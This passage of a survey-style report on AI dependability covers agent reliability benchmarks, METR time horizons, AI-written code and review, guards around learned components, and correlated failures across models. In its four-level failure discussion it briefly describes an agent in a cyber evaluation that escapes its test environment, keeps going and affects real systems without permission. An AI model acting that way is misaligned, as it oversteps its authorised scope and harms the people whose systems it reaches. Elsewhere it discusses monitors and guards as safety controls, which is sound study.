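The Princeton scores include no model released after May 2026, but later studies have run tasks more than once with newer models. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild an electronic circuit after experimenting with its pins. Each agent attempted 18 tasks twice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on 5 tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 6. The scores of the two runs differed by an average of about 15 percentage points for Astra and 16 for Opus. These differences fell to 11 and 7 points when the agents also received guidance about the circuit's function.

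Two other models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, varied little between runs only because they scored almost zero each time. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without an accuracy score. The tasks were also few and difficult, so these results provide little evidence about easier work.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found that a stronger model improved agents mainly by making their successes repeatable. The agents had to diagnose the cause of failures in computer systems, and each attempted every case three times. Replacing a model called Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. With Luna, one agent solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in its three runs, so a comparison based on a single run could easily have picked the wrong agent.

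### How task length affects reliability

METR measures how long a task can be before an agent becomes too unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed with a given probability. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. METR assumes that success falls with task length along a logistic curve, which can be written as

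ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *P* is the probability of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply *P* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is 0 and *P* is 50%. For an 80% chance of success, the right side must be ln 4, so the task has to be shorter than *h*.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a user who needs it to succeed 80% of the time, rather than half the time, must give it tasks about a quarter as long. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated 50% horizon was nearly five hours, the longest METR had published at that point, but the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon but a longer 80% horizon, 32 minutes. Which of the last two models is better depends on how often the user needs it to succeed.

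Many users need a success rate far above 80%. If the same curve held for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at higher probabilities, its 99% horizon would be about 38 seconds. That figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's smooth upward trend does too. METR also had too few long tasks to put a firm upper limit on the horizon of Opus 4.5. METR (2026) has since re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks, and most of the new estimates lie within the earlier margins of error.

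The gap between the horizons does not show whether an agent is consistent. An 80% success rate on 27-minute tasks could mean that the agent always completes the same four tasks in five and always fails the fifth, or that it has an 80% chance of completing each one. The difference would matter greatly to the airline, and only repeated runs of each task can reveal it.

The horizons also show a different pattern of progress from the Princeton scores. In METR's original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. By this measure, work that needs 80% reliability was becoming possible as quickly as work that needs only 50%, although the tasks at 80% were much shorter.

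### Two objections

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study as long as agents fall short of perfect accuracy. They are responding to the view that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that completed every task would be perfectly consistent and could justifiably be certain of every answer, but current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues expect researchers to keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same average can fail in very different ways, like the airline's two agents.

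By their formula, an agent's average success rate guarantees high consistency only if it is close to 100%. If that rate is *a*, the agent's average outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

The evidence suggests that capability helps well before that point. The results for Sol and the high consistency of the four most accurate agents in the Princeton experiment support the objection. However, the researchers found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable. Progress can even lower consistency for a while, because an agent that always failed a task may begin to complete it half the time. Users will also give a more capable agent harder tasks, where it may again succeed only sometimes. The objection is partly right about a fixed set of tasks, but it is a poor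 reason to stop measuring reliability.

The second objection is that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas for a novel does not want the same list every time. An agent that can try several routes to a solution may also cope better with obstacles than one that follows a fixed plan. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and reply that users can give a dimension less weight or leave it out.

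This reply is sensible for an individual buyer but weakens the case for the overall score. If a novelist and a bank should weigh the dimensions differently, a ranking with equal weights may suit neither. The objection also applies more to an agent's methods than to its outcomes, since even the novelist would probably want a usable list every time.

The researchers suggest that the required reliability should depend on how independently an agent works. If a programmer reviews every suggestion from a coding assistant, an inconsistent suggestion is mostly an annoyance. When an agent issues refunds without review, its mistakes take effect immediately. An agent that fails unpredictably in 10% of cases might therefore be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable for issuing refunds.

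### Four levels of agent failure

A low score does not show what needs repair. Pan and colleagues divide agent failures into four levels, each of which needs different controls.

A component failure occurs when the model, its data or the supporting software goes wrong. One example is Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. Checking the chatbot's answers against the written policy might have prevented the mistake.

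At the second level, each output may look plausible, but the agent manages the sequence of steps badly. Suppose a refund goes through but the confirmation does not arrive. If the agent repeats the payment without first checking the account, it pays the customer twice.

The third level is conduct, which covers actions that break rules on matters such as authorisation, honesty or privacy. For example, a caller might give an airline agent her booking reference without being asked, and the agent might change her flight without checking her identity. If she is the passenger, she gets the right flight, and the change counts as a success on a benchmark that checks only the database. But a stranger who guessed the reference could have changed her flight in the same way. Pan and colleagues propose giving an agent instructions as careful as those for a junior operator, and enforcing its permissions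 with a separate program that it cannot override.

The fourth level covers networks of agents and the organisations that run them. An airline's coordinating agent might ask a second agent to refund a customer but leave out the £500 limit on refunds. The second agent then pays £800, although it has followed its instructions exactly. Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Xu and colleagues in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions in some systems, even as the agents completed more tasks. They recommend checking every important action against the original authorisation instead of a summary passed from one agent to the next. (Agents that use the same model also tend to fail together, which matters for redundancy.)

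One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues apply them to cyber evaluations like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. An agent finds a way out of its test environment (component), keeps going when it should stop (operating loop) and affects real systems without permission (conduct), while the people in charge don't supervise the test closely enough (governance). The first label is debatable, since the faulty component was the test environment and finding a way out of it may show that the agent works well.

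The Princeton experiment could detect failures at only some of these levels. Its success rates reflect many failures of components and operating loops, and its safety score reflects some failures of conduct. But both benchmarks test one agent at a time, so they cannot show how several agents might fail together.

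## Dependability of software written by AI

AI agents and coding assistants write a growing share of software, including software that contains no trained model. Suppose the developers of a photo website ask an assistant for a function that shrinks uploaded pictures. The assistant's code puts the name of each uploaded file into a command that the server's operating system runs. This works for ordinary names such as "beach.jpg". But someone could upload a picture whose name contains a second command, such as one that deletes every file in the folder, and the server would run that command too.

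The assistant has failed, because developers who request such a function implicitly expect it to be safe. Its failure becomes a development fault in the website. The fault stays dormant until a malicious file name activates it, which may take years or never happen. A reviewer may notice the insecure line first, or the site may never accept files from strangers, so a coding tool's failure rate does not carry over directly to the products it helps to build.

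This fault is easier to repair than one in a trained model because it is in ordinary code that a programmer can read and correct. But it is hard to find among thousands of other lines that none of the developers wrote.

AI researchers know how models come to make such mistakes, and software engineers know which ones matter over a program's lifetime. According to ACQUIRE's call for papers, the current emphasis on benchmark accuracy obscures practical risks, such as code whose origin nobody can trace. ACQUIRE asks both groups for evidence that others can audit and reproduce. ReSAISE's topics include AI that generates code, tests it, looks for vulnerabilities and repairs them. Different people doing these jobs can correct one another's mistakes, but if models do all of them, mistakes that the models share may go uncorrected.

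### Comparing AI-written and human-written code

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions from public projects with AI-written versions of the same functions. They had three models write each function from its name, its inputs and its programmer's short description. They then checked every version with static analysers, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it.

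For ordinary defects, neither people nor models were clearly better. In Python, the analyser flagged 55% of the human functions and between 39% and 62% of the AI functions, depending on the model. Nearly half of the human findings came from a single rule, against using parts of a program that its authors have marked as internal, which programmers often break on purpose. The security results differed more:

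| Author | Python functions with a security finding | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI models | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Command injection, the fault in the photo website, was six times as common in the OpenAI model's Python code as in human code (13,419 findings against 2,243). In C, however, human code had more of the most serious findings (13,565, against 5,941 to 11,491 for the models), mostly because it could write outside the memory allotted to it. Qwen's figure for C is low partly because 16% of its C outputs were empty or malformed, so the analyser could find little in them.

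These findings are warnings, and nobody confirmed that each was a real fault or tested whether the functions worked correctly. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think the models left out error handling and input checks, and a static analyser may not detect such omissions. The models are also old. The OpenAI model that generated the Python and Java code was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

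The researchers therefore tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 difficult tasks. Its code had about as many ordinary defects as the human programmers' code (933 against 947), but it had security findings on 30.2% of tasks, compared with 22.7% for the human code. Most of that gap came from Python. The researchers had chosen the tasks because older models made similar mistakes on them, which may put any model at a disadvantage.

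AI-generated code that developers have chosen to keep looks better. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and compared the code they described with older human code from the same projects. The AI code triggered 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines and the human code 13.56, while high-risk alerts were about equally common (0.51 and 0.52).

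These results are compatible with those of Improta and colleagues. Models may write less secure code than people, and developers may correct or discard much of it before it enters a project. If so, human checking contributes a great deal to the dependability of AI-written software. Developers who label AI code may also be more careful than those who do not.

### More code and less reading

A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month,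 a factor of 2.09. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers associate a factor of about 1.46 with AI use.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards, and the number without human review rose from 11 to about 99, roughly a ninefold increase.

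The usual signs of trouble changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

Review is also limited in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people worked with AI, changes by contributors with little responsibility for the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than changes by core members. In a survey of AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. The gap disappeared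 after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for much of it.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. The study covered more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The paper attributes the difference to later stages that still need people, such as review.

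In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, *X*, with human effort, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight, the stage produces

output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When *X* and *H* both equal 1, output is 1. Raising *X* alone by 180%, to 2.8, raises output only to 1.24, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26. To produce more, people must work more or faster, or leave part of the stage to machines. The company that He and colleagues studied relied partly on more human review but mostly on automated review.

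Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The modest rise in releases may mean that people are filtering out bad code, or that good and bad code alike are still waiting to be released.

### What revert rates can show

A stable revert rate is fairly good evidence that AI-written changes did not often break the product in ways people noticed quickly. If they had, developers would probably have reverted more of them.

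The revert rate is poor evidence about dormant faults. The photo website's insecure function would count as a success until somebody attacked it. Developers also repair many faults with a new change rather than a revert, especially if later code depends on the faulty part. At the company, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether these fixes repaired new AI-written code or old defects. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository, but the researchers looked only 7 and 14 days ahead. Mao and colleagues also found little difference between AI and human code after 7 days, but the AI code needed more follow-up changes over 30 and 90 days.

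The revert rate also has the wrong denominator for judging a product, because it is measured per pull request, while users experience failures per hour or per use. If 1% of pull requests contain a serious fault, a company that goes from 1,000 pull requests a month to 3,100 will add 31 such faults a month instead of 10, at the same rate.

Merge rates show even less, because lenient reviewers merge more. He and colleagues claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

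### Whether review can still suffice

Some developers and researchers conclude that human review can no longer protect software. They argue that review works only if the reviewer understands a change well enough to notice its faults. People can understand only a limited amount of code in a day, and AI tools increase code output faster than companies add reviewers. More code therefore enters products without anyone understanding it. If no other check finds the faults that reviewers would have found, the products become less dependable.

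There is good evidence that reviewers' capacity is limited. The median reviewer at the company commented on about three pull requests a month before and after the increase, but approved about twice as many without comment. AI-written code does not seem quicker to review either. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others of similar size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code, although He and colleagues found no such increase.

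The growing gap between the amount of code and the capacity to review it is partly a choice, however, because a company can refuse to merge code that nobody has read. It is unclear how many faults reviewers used to catch. If they caught few, reviewing less would do little immediate harm, which would also explain the stable revert rate. But review also spreads knowledge of a program, which matters when someone has to repair it. Shaw points out that the reasons for a design often exist only in people's heads, so they cannot be recovered from the code.

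The most common replies reject the premise that no other check will do.

### When one model writes the code and its tests

In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) recommends that developers submit evidence, such as automated tests, with each change and use human review to judge the change's risk and intent. A model can write tests as quickly as it writes code, and a computer can run thousands of them in minutes.

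But if one model writes both the code and its tests, the same mistake can appear in both. Suppose an airline lets children under two fly free, and the model misreads the rule as "two or under". It writes code that lets two-year-olds fly free and a test that checks that they do. The code passes the test, which appears to be independent confirmation that the code is correct.

When a model writes both code and tests, mistakes shared by the two can remove much of the benefit of testing. Suppose 10% of the model's functions are wrong, and its tests miss one wrong function in ten, regardless of the kind of mistake. Then 1% of all functions are wrong but pass. Now suppose half of the wrong functions come from misunderstandings that the tests share. All of these pass (5% of the total), as do a tenth of the others (0.5%), so 5.5% of all functions are wrong but pass.

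These percentages do not come from such an experiment, but there is some evidence that models repeat one another's mistakes. Improta and colleagues gave 600 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, and on 62.8% of them its code contained the same class of fault as the code of older models. Some of this agreement comes from the tasks. For example, a common warning in C flags inputs that a programmer could easily swap by accident. The prompt specified the inputs, so a human author would have triggered the warning too. The study also did not involve tests. A direct experiment would compare the faults that a model's own tests miss with those that independently written tests miss.

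Developers can reduce the problem by writing the expected results themselves. Someone who knows the airline's rules can check ten examples much faster than 500 lines of code. If the model writes the tests before the code, it cannot copy the code's behaviour into them, but it may still misread the requirement in the same way for both. Tests from the same model can still detect crashes, which requires no expected result, and show when a later change alters existing behaviour.

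Automated review has the same weakness if the reviewing model shares the author's misunderstandings. A study of review discussions listed on Hugging Face found that decisions were faster when AI agents were involved, but reviews were not consistently better.

### Proofs and low-consequence code

Burns and colleagues want models to produce machine-checked proofs along with their programs. This avoids part of the problem because the proof checker is a conventional program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A model can therefore make any number of mistakes while looking for a proof, and people need to read only the specification.

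They do need to read the specification, because a model that misread the airline's rule could write the mistake into it and then prove, correctly, that the code meets it. A specification can also be incomplete. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Shaw warns against assuming that formal specifications can capture everything people care about. Proofs are most useful where the requirement is short and precise, as for a compression program whose files must unpack to exactly the original data. They are little help in showing that customers will understand a web page.

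A simpler response is to use AI tools only for code whose failure would do little harm. By Shaw's standard of sufficient correctness, an internal sales chart that a manager looks at every morning needs much less checking than a program that pays refunds unattended.

This is sensible, but it requires developers to know in advance which code is harmless. Shaw describes an engineer in semiconductor manufacturing who collected data for his own component's internal use. When he changed what he collected, other teams complained because their software had come to depend on the data. She also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which in July 2024 distributed a flawed configuration file that disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems, including some in hospitals and airlines. The company had validated its last release of program code, but this update contained only data.

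He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. A company that did both could at least reconsider its decision when a harmless program was put to a more important use.

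## Guards, redundancy and diverse models

Unread code and trained models that nobody can interpret may both contain faults that their owners cannot find. Engineers can limit the damage by surrounding such a component with simpler parts that they understand, or researchers can keep working on the component until it deserves trust.

### Trust in the component or in the architecture

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the dependability perspective from the trustworthy perspective. They favour the first, which places as little trust as possible in the AI component.

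Critical systems need failure rates so low that testing alone cannot demonstrate them, and nobody understands a large neural network well enough to make up for the limits of testing. But people can often describe the worst outcomes in simple terms, such as a drone leaving its permitted airspace or a medical pump exceeding a dose limit. A guard, which is a short conventional program, can prevent such an outcome, and engineers can verify it by ordinary methods. They should therefore base the safety claim on the guard rather than on the network.

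Supporters of the trustworthy perspective deny that a simple program can always prevent the worst outcomes. For example, no short program can tell whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. Where no simple check exists, safety depends on the model. Even where one exists, developers need a good model, because a drone cannot finish its work if its guard keeps interrupting it. These points show that trustworthy components would be valuable, but the argument also requires that training, analysis and testing can provide enough evidence to trust one, which is much harder to defend.

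Bloomfield and Rushby see a continuum between the two views. A driverless car's guards may need trained models to perceive the road, and someone then has to examine those models as thoroughly as current methods allow. The practical question is how much of a safety claim should depend on these models.

### Proofs and explanations

Some of the best evidence for trusting components comes from verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a network behaves correctly for a whole range of inputs. The small model from the discussion of retraining shows the idea. Before retraining, it calculated

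score = 2 × (leg-like shapes) − 3 × (flat surface)

and called an object a pedestrian if the score was above zero. Suppose an object has the values 0.9 and 0.2, and camera noise can change each by at most 0.1. The lowest possible score is then 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.7, so the output is "pedestrian" for every input in that range, including all those that nobody has tested.

Real networks are harder to verify because many of their neurons either pass on a value or output zero. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a tool that avoids checking most of these combinations, and applied it to experimental networks of this size designed to prevent aircraft collisions. They proved, for example, that the networks they checked would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching,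 within stated limits of distance, angle and speed.

This worked partly because the inputs were a few measured quantities, which let engineers state the property they wanted. Image classifiers have no such specification, so researchers usually prove that small changes to a particular picture do not change the output. Such a proof does not cover the pedestrian carrying a large board, whose image differs too much from every picture in the training data. It can also hold for a picture that the model gets wrong.

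Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's intermediate values represent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas, and when they replaced it with activity representing California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence about how the model reached that answer. However, the researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Explaining one answer also does not rule out a different, faulty mechanism on another input, so for now interpretability is better suited to finding faults than to showing that none remain.

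Engineers in regulated industries have taken the second perspective seriously. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists seven main challenges identified by specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railways. Six, including robustness and verifiability, are mainly about the learned component, its data or its specification. The seventh, resilience, is about the system around it. The group limited its study to models that finish learning before they enter service, which is the easier case.

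### A guard for a drone

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate guards with an aircraft that has to stay inside a permitted airspace. Suppose that a neural network flies a drone over a farm and chooses its own route to photograph the crops. The guard is a separate conventional program that stores a map of the farm's boundary. Several times a second, it reads the drone's position and speed from its own sensors and calculates how much room the drone would need to stop:

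distance needed = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *e*

Here *v* is the speed towards the boundary, *t* is the delay before braking starts, *a* is the deceleration, and *e* is the largest likely error in the position. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, the drone needs 10 + 40 + 5 = 55 metres. When it comes within 55 metres of the boundary, the guard disconnects the network from the motors, stops the drone and flies it back.

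The guard's calculation does not depend on how the network chose its route, so engineers can replace the network without verifying the guard again. But they have to make sure the network cannot override the guard. They also need to allow for strong winds, and for a satellite signal that fails or gives a false position. The guard only keeps the drone inside the boundary, so the drone can still hit a tractor there.

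### When the guard has to perceive the world

A guard for a driverless car could use almost the same formula, but it would need the distance to the nearest person in the car's path, which a satellite receiver cannot supply. The guard has to get that distance from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and usually needs a trained model to interpret their signals. The guard may then make the same mistakes as the component it checks.

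On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, the car was travelling at 45 miles per hour and detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. It kept tracking her but never correctly predicted her path.

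*Blind Spot*, a shorter account of the crash, explains that the system restarted its tracking each time its classification of the pedestrian changed, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. About 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

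The software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid Herzberg. Braking could still have made the collision less severe, but Uber's design did not allow emergency braking for that purpose alone and relied on the operator to take over. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

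The crash supports the architectural view because guards outside the learned component could have kept the classifier's mistakes from being fatal. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers more than 100 metres in 5.6 seconds, and on a dry road it can stop in about 40 metres, allowing for a half-second delay. The Volvo had its own systems for avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, but they were designed to switch off during tests of Uber's software. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked on the remaining one.

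The Herzberg case also shows how hard a guard's task can be. A guard could have ignored how the system classified Herzberg and followed her changing position, since a person, a bicycle and a car are all reasons to brake. But it would still have had to link successive detections and decide whether she would stay clear of the car, since it could not brake for everyone on the pavement.

Her changing classification was a warning sign, because an object cannot change from a car into a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a perception system that predicts what its sensors should report next and treats a large difference as a sign that its model of the world is wrong. They also suggest dividing the operating conditions into small parts and assessing perception separately in each. These measures reduce, but do not eliminate, engineers' need to trust learned perception.

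### Unfamiliar inputs and refusals to answer

Another kind of guard looks for inputs on which the model is likely to fail. Some monitors compare the model's intermediate values for a new picture with its values for training pictures, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Others use the model's confidence in its answer. After an alarm, a car might slow down or rely on another sensor.

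False alarms are a serious problem when the danger is rare. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor detects 90% of these but raises an alarm on 5% of familiar pictures. In 100,000 pictures, it would detect 90 unfamiliar ones, miss 10 and raise 4,995 false alarms, so more than 98% of its alarms would be false. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unfamiliar pictures.

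Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to error. A classifier may correctly handle its first picture of a snowy street. But a pedestrian carrying a board may produce intermediate values typical of a road sign, so the monitor raises no alarm.

A model can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention or the reject option. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or passes the case to a person. This is sensible for a single case, but a system that always abstained would count as perfectly reliable, so developers need to report how often a model abstains as well as how often its answers are wrong. Abstention also requires the model to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, which the most accurate agent in the Princeton experiment could barely do.

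Aad van Moorsel's 2026 keynote compared the reject option and ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, with classical fault tolerance. According to the abstract in Li's *Co-Chair (TPC Chair)'s Report* (2026), both methods have direct counterparts in dependable hardware and software. The reject option resembles a component that stops when it detects an internal error, and an ensemble resembles three computers that vote. But van Moorsel regards the methods' motivation, justification and implementation as quite different from those of their counterparts.

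The justification may be the most important difference. If two copies of a calculation on a chip give different results, at least one must be wrong, whereas a low confidence score from a neural network is only statistical evidence of a mistake. Engineers use three computers because a random hardware fault is unlikely to hit two of them at once. AI researchers often use ensembles simply because they raise average accuracy, which does not require the models to fail independently. Van Moorsel adds that faults in AI are hard to identify and, for generative AI, underspecified.

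A common way to catch a language model's mistakes is to have a second model judge its answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using about 14,000 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models. A judge accepted only answers that matched its own. It therefore missed a mistake when both models chose the same wrong option, and rejected a correct answer when its own was wrong. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

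The worst case involved a model from Google and one from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. If one had judged the other, it would have missed nearly all of these mistakes. The researchers knew of no public information linking the two models.

### The arithmetic of two failures

Suppose two components each fail once in 10,000 uses, and that the system fails only if both do. Multiplying the probabilities gives one failure in 100 million:

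10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

This would spare engineers from demonstrating 10⁻⁸ by testing. The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one component doesn't make a failure of the other more likely.

In the 1980s, Eckhardt and Lee showed why this assumption is usually too optimistic, even when two teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a component built for this task fails on input *x*. If two components come from separate teams working in the same way, the probability that both fail on that input is θ(*x*)². The probability that both fail in use is the average of θ² over all inputs. By the definition of variance, the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

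P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result of the simple multiplication. The second cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 1% of inputs are so hard that each of two components fails on them half the time, while neither ever fails on the rest. Each component's overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so multiplying the two rates gives a predicted joint failure rate of 0.0025%. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs, or 100 times the predicted rate.

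The difference is greater for more reliable components. If only one input in 5,000 is hard, each component fails once in 10,000 uses. Both fail together once in 20,000 uses, so adding the second component only halves the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption that components fail independently when a system needs the low failure rates required for life-critical use. To show that two components fail together only once in 100 million uses, engineers would have to run them together for hundreds of millions of uses, and could then measure the system's failure rate directly.

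### Programs by students and by coding agents

N-version programming applies this kind of redundancy to software. Several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of the assumption that such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

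Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 in all were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, we would expect only about 0.0002 such cases per million inputs if the failures were independent. The students had also given surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem they found hardest.

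Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment shows only that engineers cannot calculate the benefit of redundancy by multiplying failure rates, not that redundancy is useless.

Cost was the other obstacle to N-version programming, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, and language models have greatly reduced it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if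 the programs failed independently.

Most of these shared failures came from the test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which the researchers could calculate a correlation, there were 81 in which both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

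Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method. They tried all 17,296 groups of three programs, and majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one poor program accounts for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173, so most of the improvement comes from outvoting that program. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three members make.

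A larger study also found a modest benefit. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming problems from 12 models in five languages. They counted a solution as correct only if it passed every test. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. Independent failures would have raised it to about 0.95, so voting achieved 44% of the possible gain. When all the solutions came from one model, it achieved less than 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

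### Mistakes that language models share

The same pattern appears when language models answer questions directly. On the questions that Kim and colleagues used for their judges, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, covering 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

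The finding about accurate models is worrying because a developer looking for a second opinion will naturally choose another good model. But mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the finding, since two good models can give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. The models are also at least a year old, though later results suggest that the problem persists.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one was right.

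Comparing answers can be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This catches every mistake except those that both programs make in the same way, though it delays some trains. It would work poorly for the legal questions, because the models so often give the same wrong answer.

### Choosing components with different weaknesses

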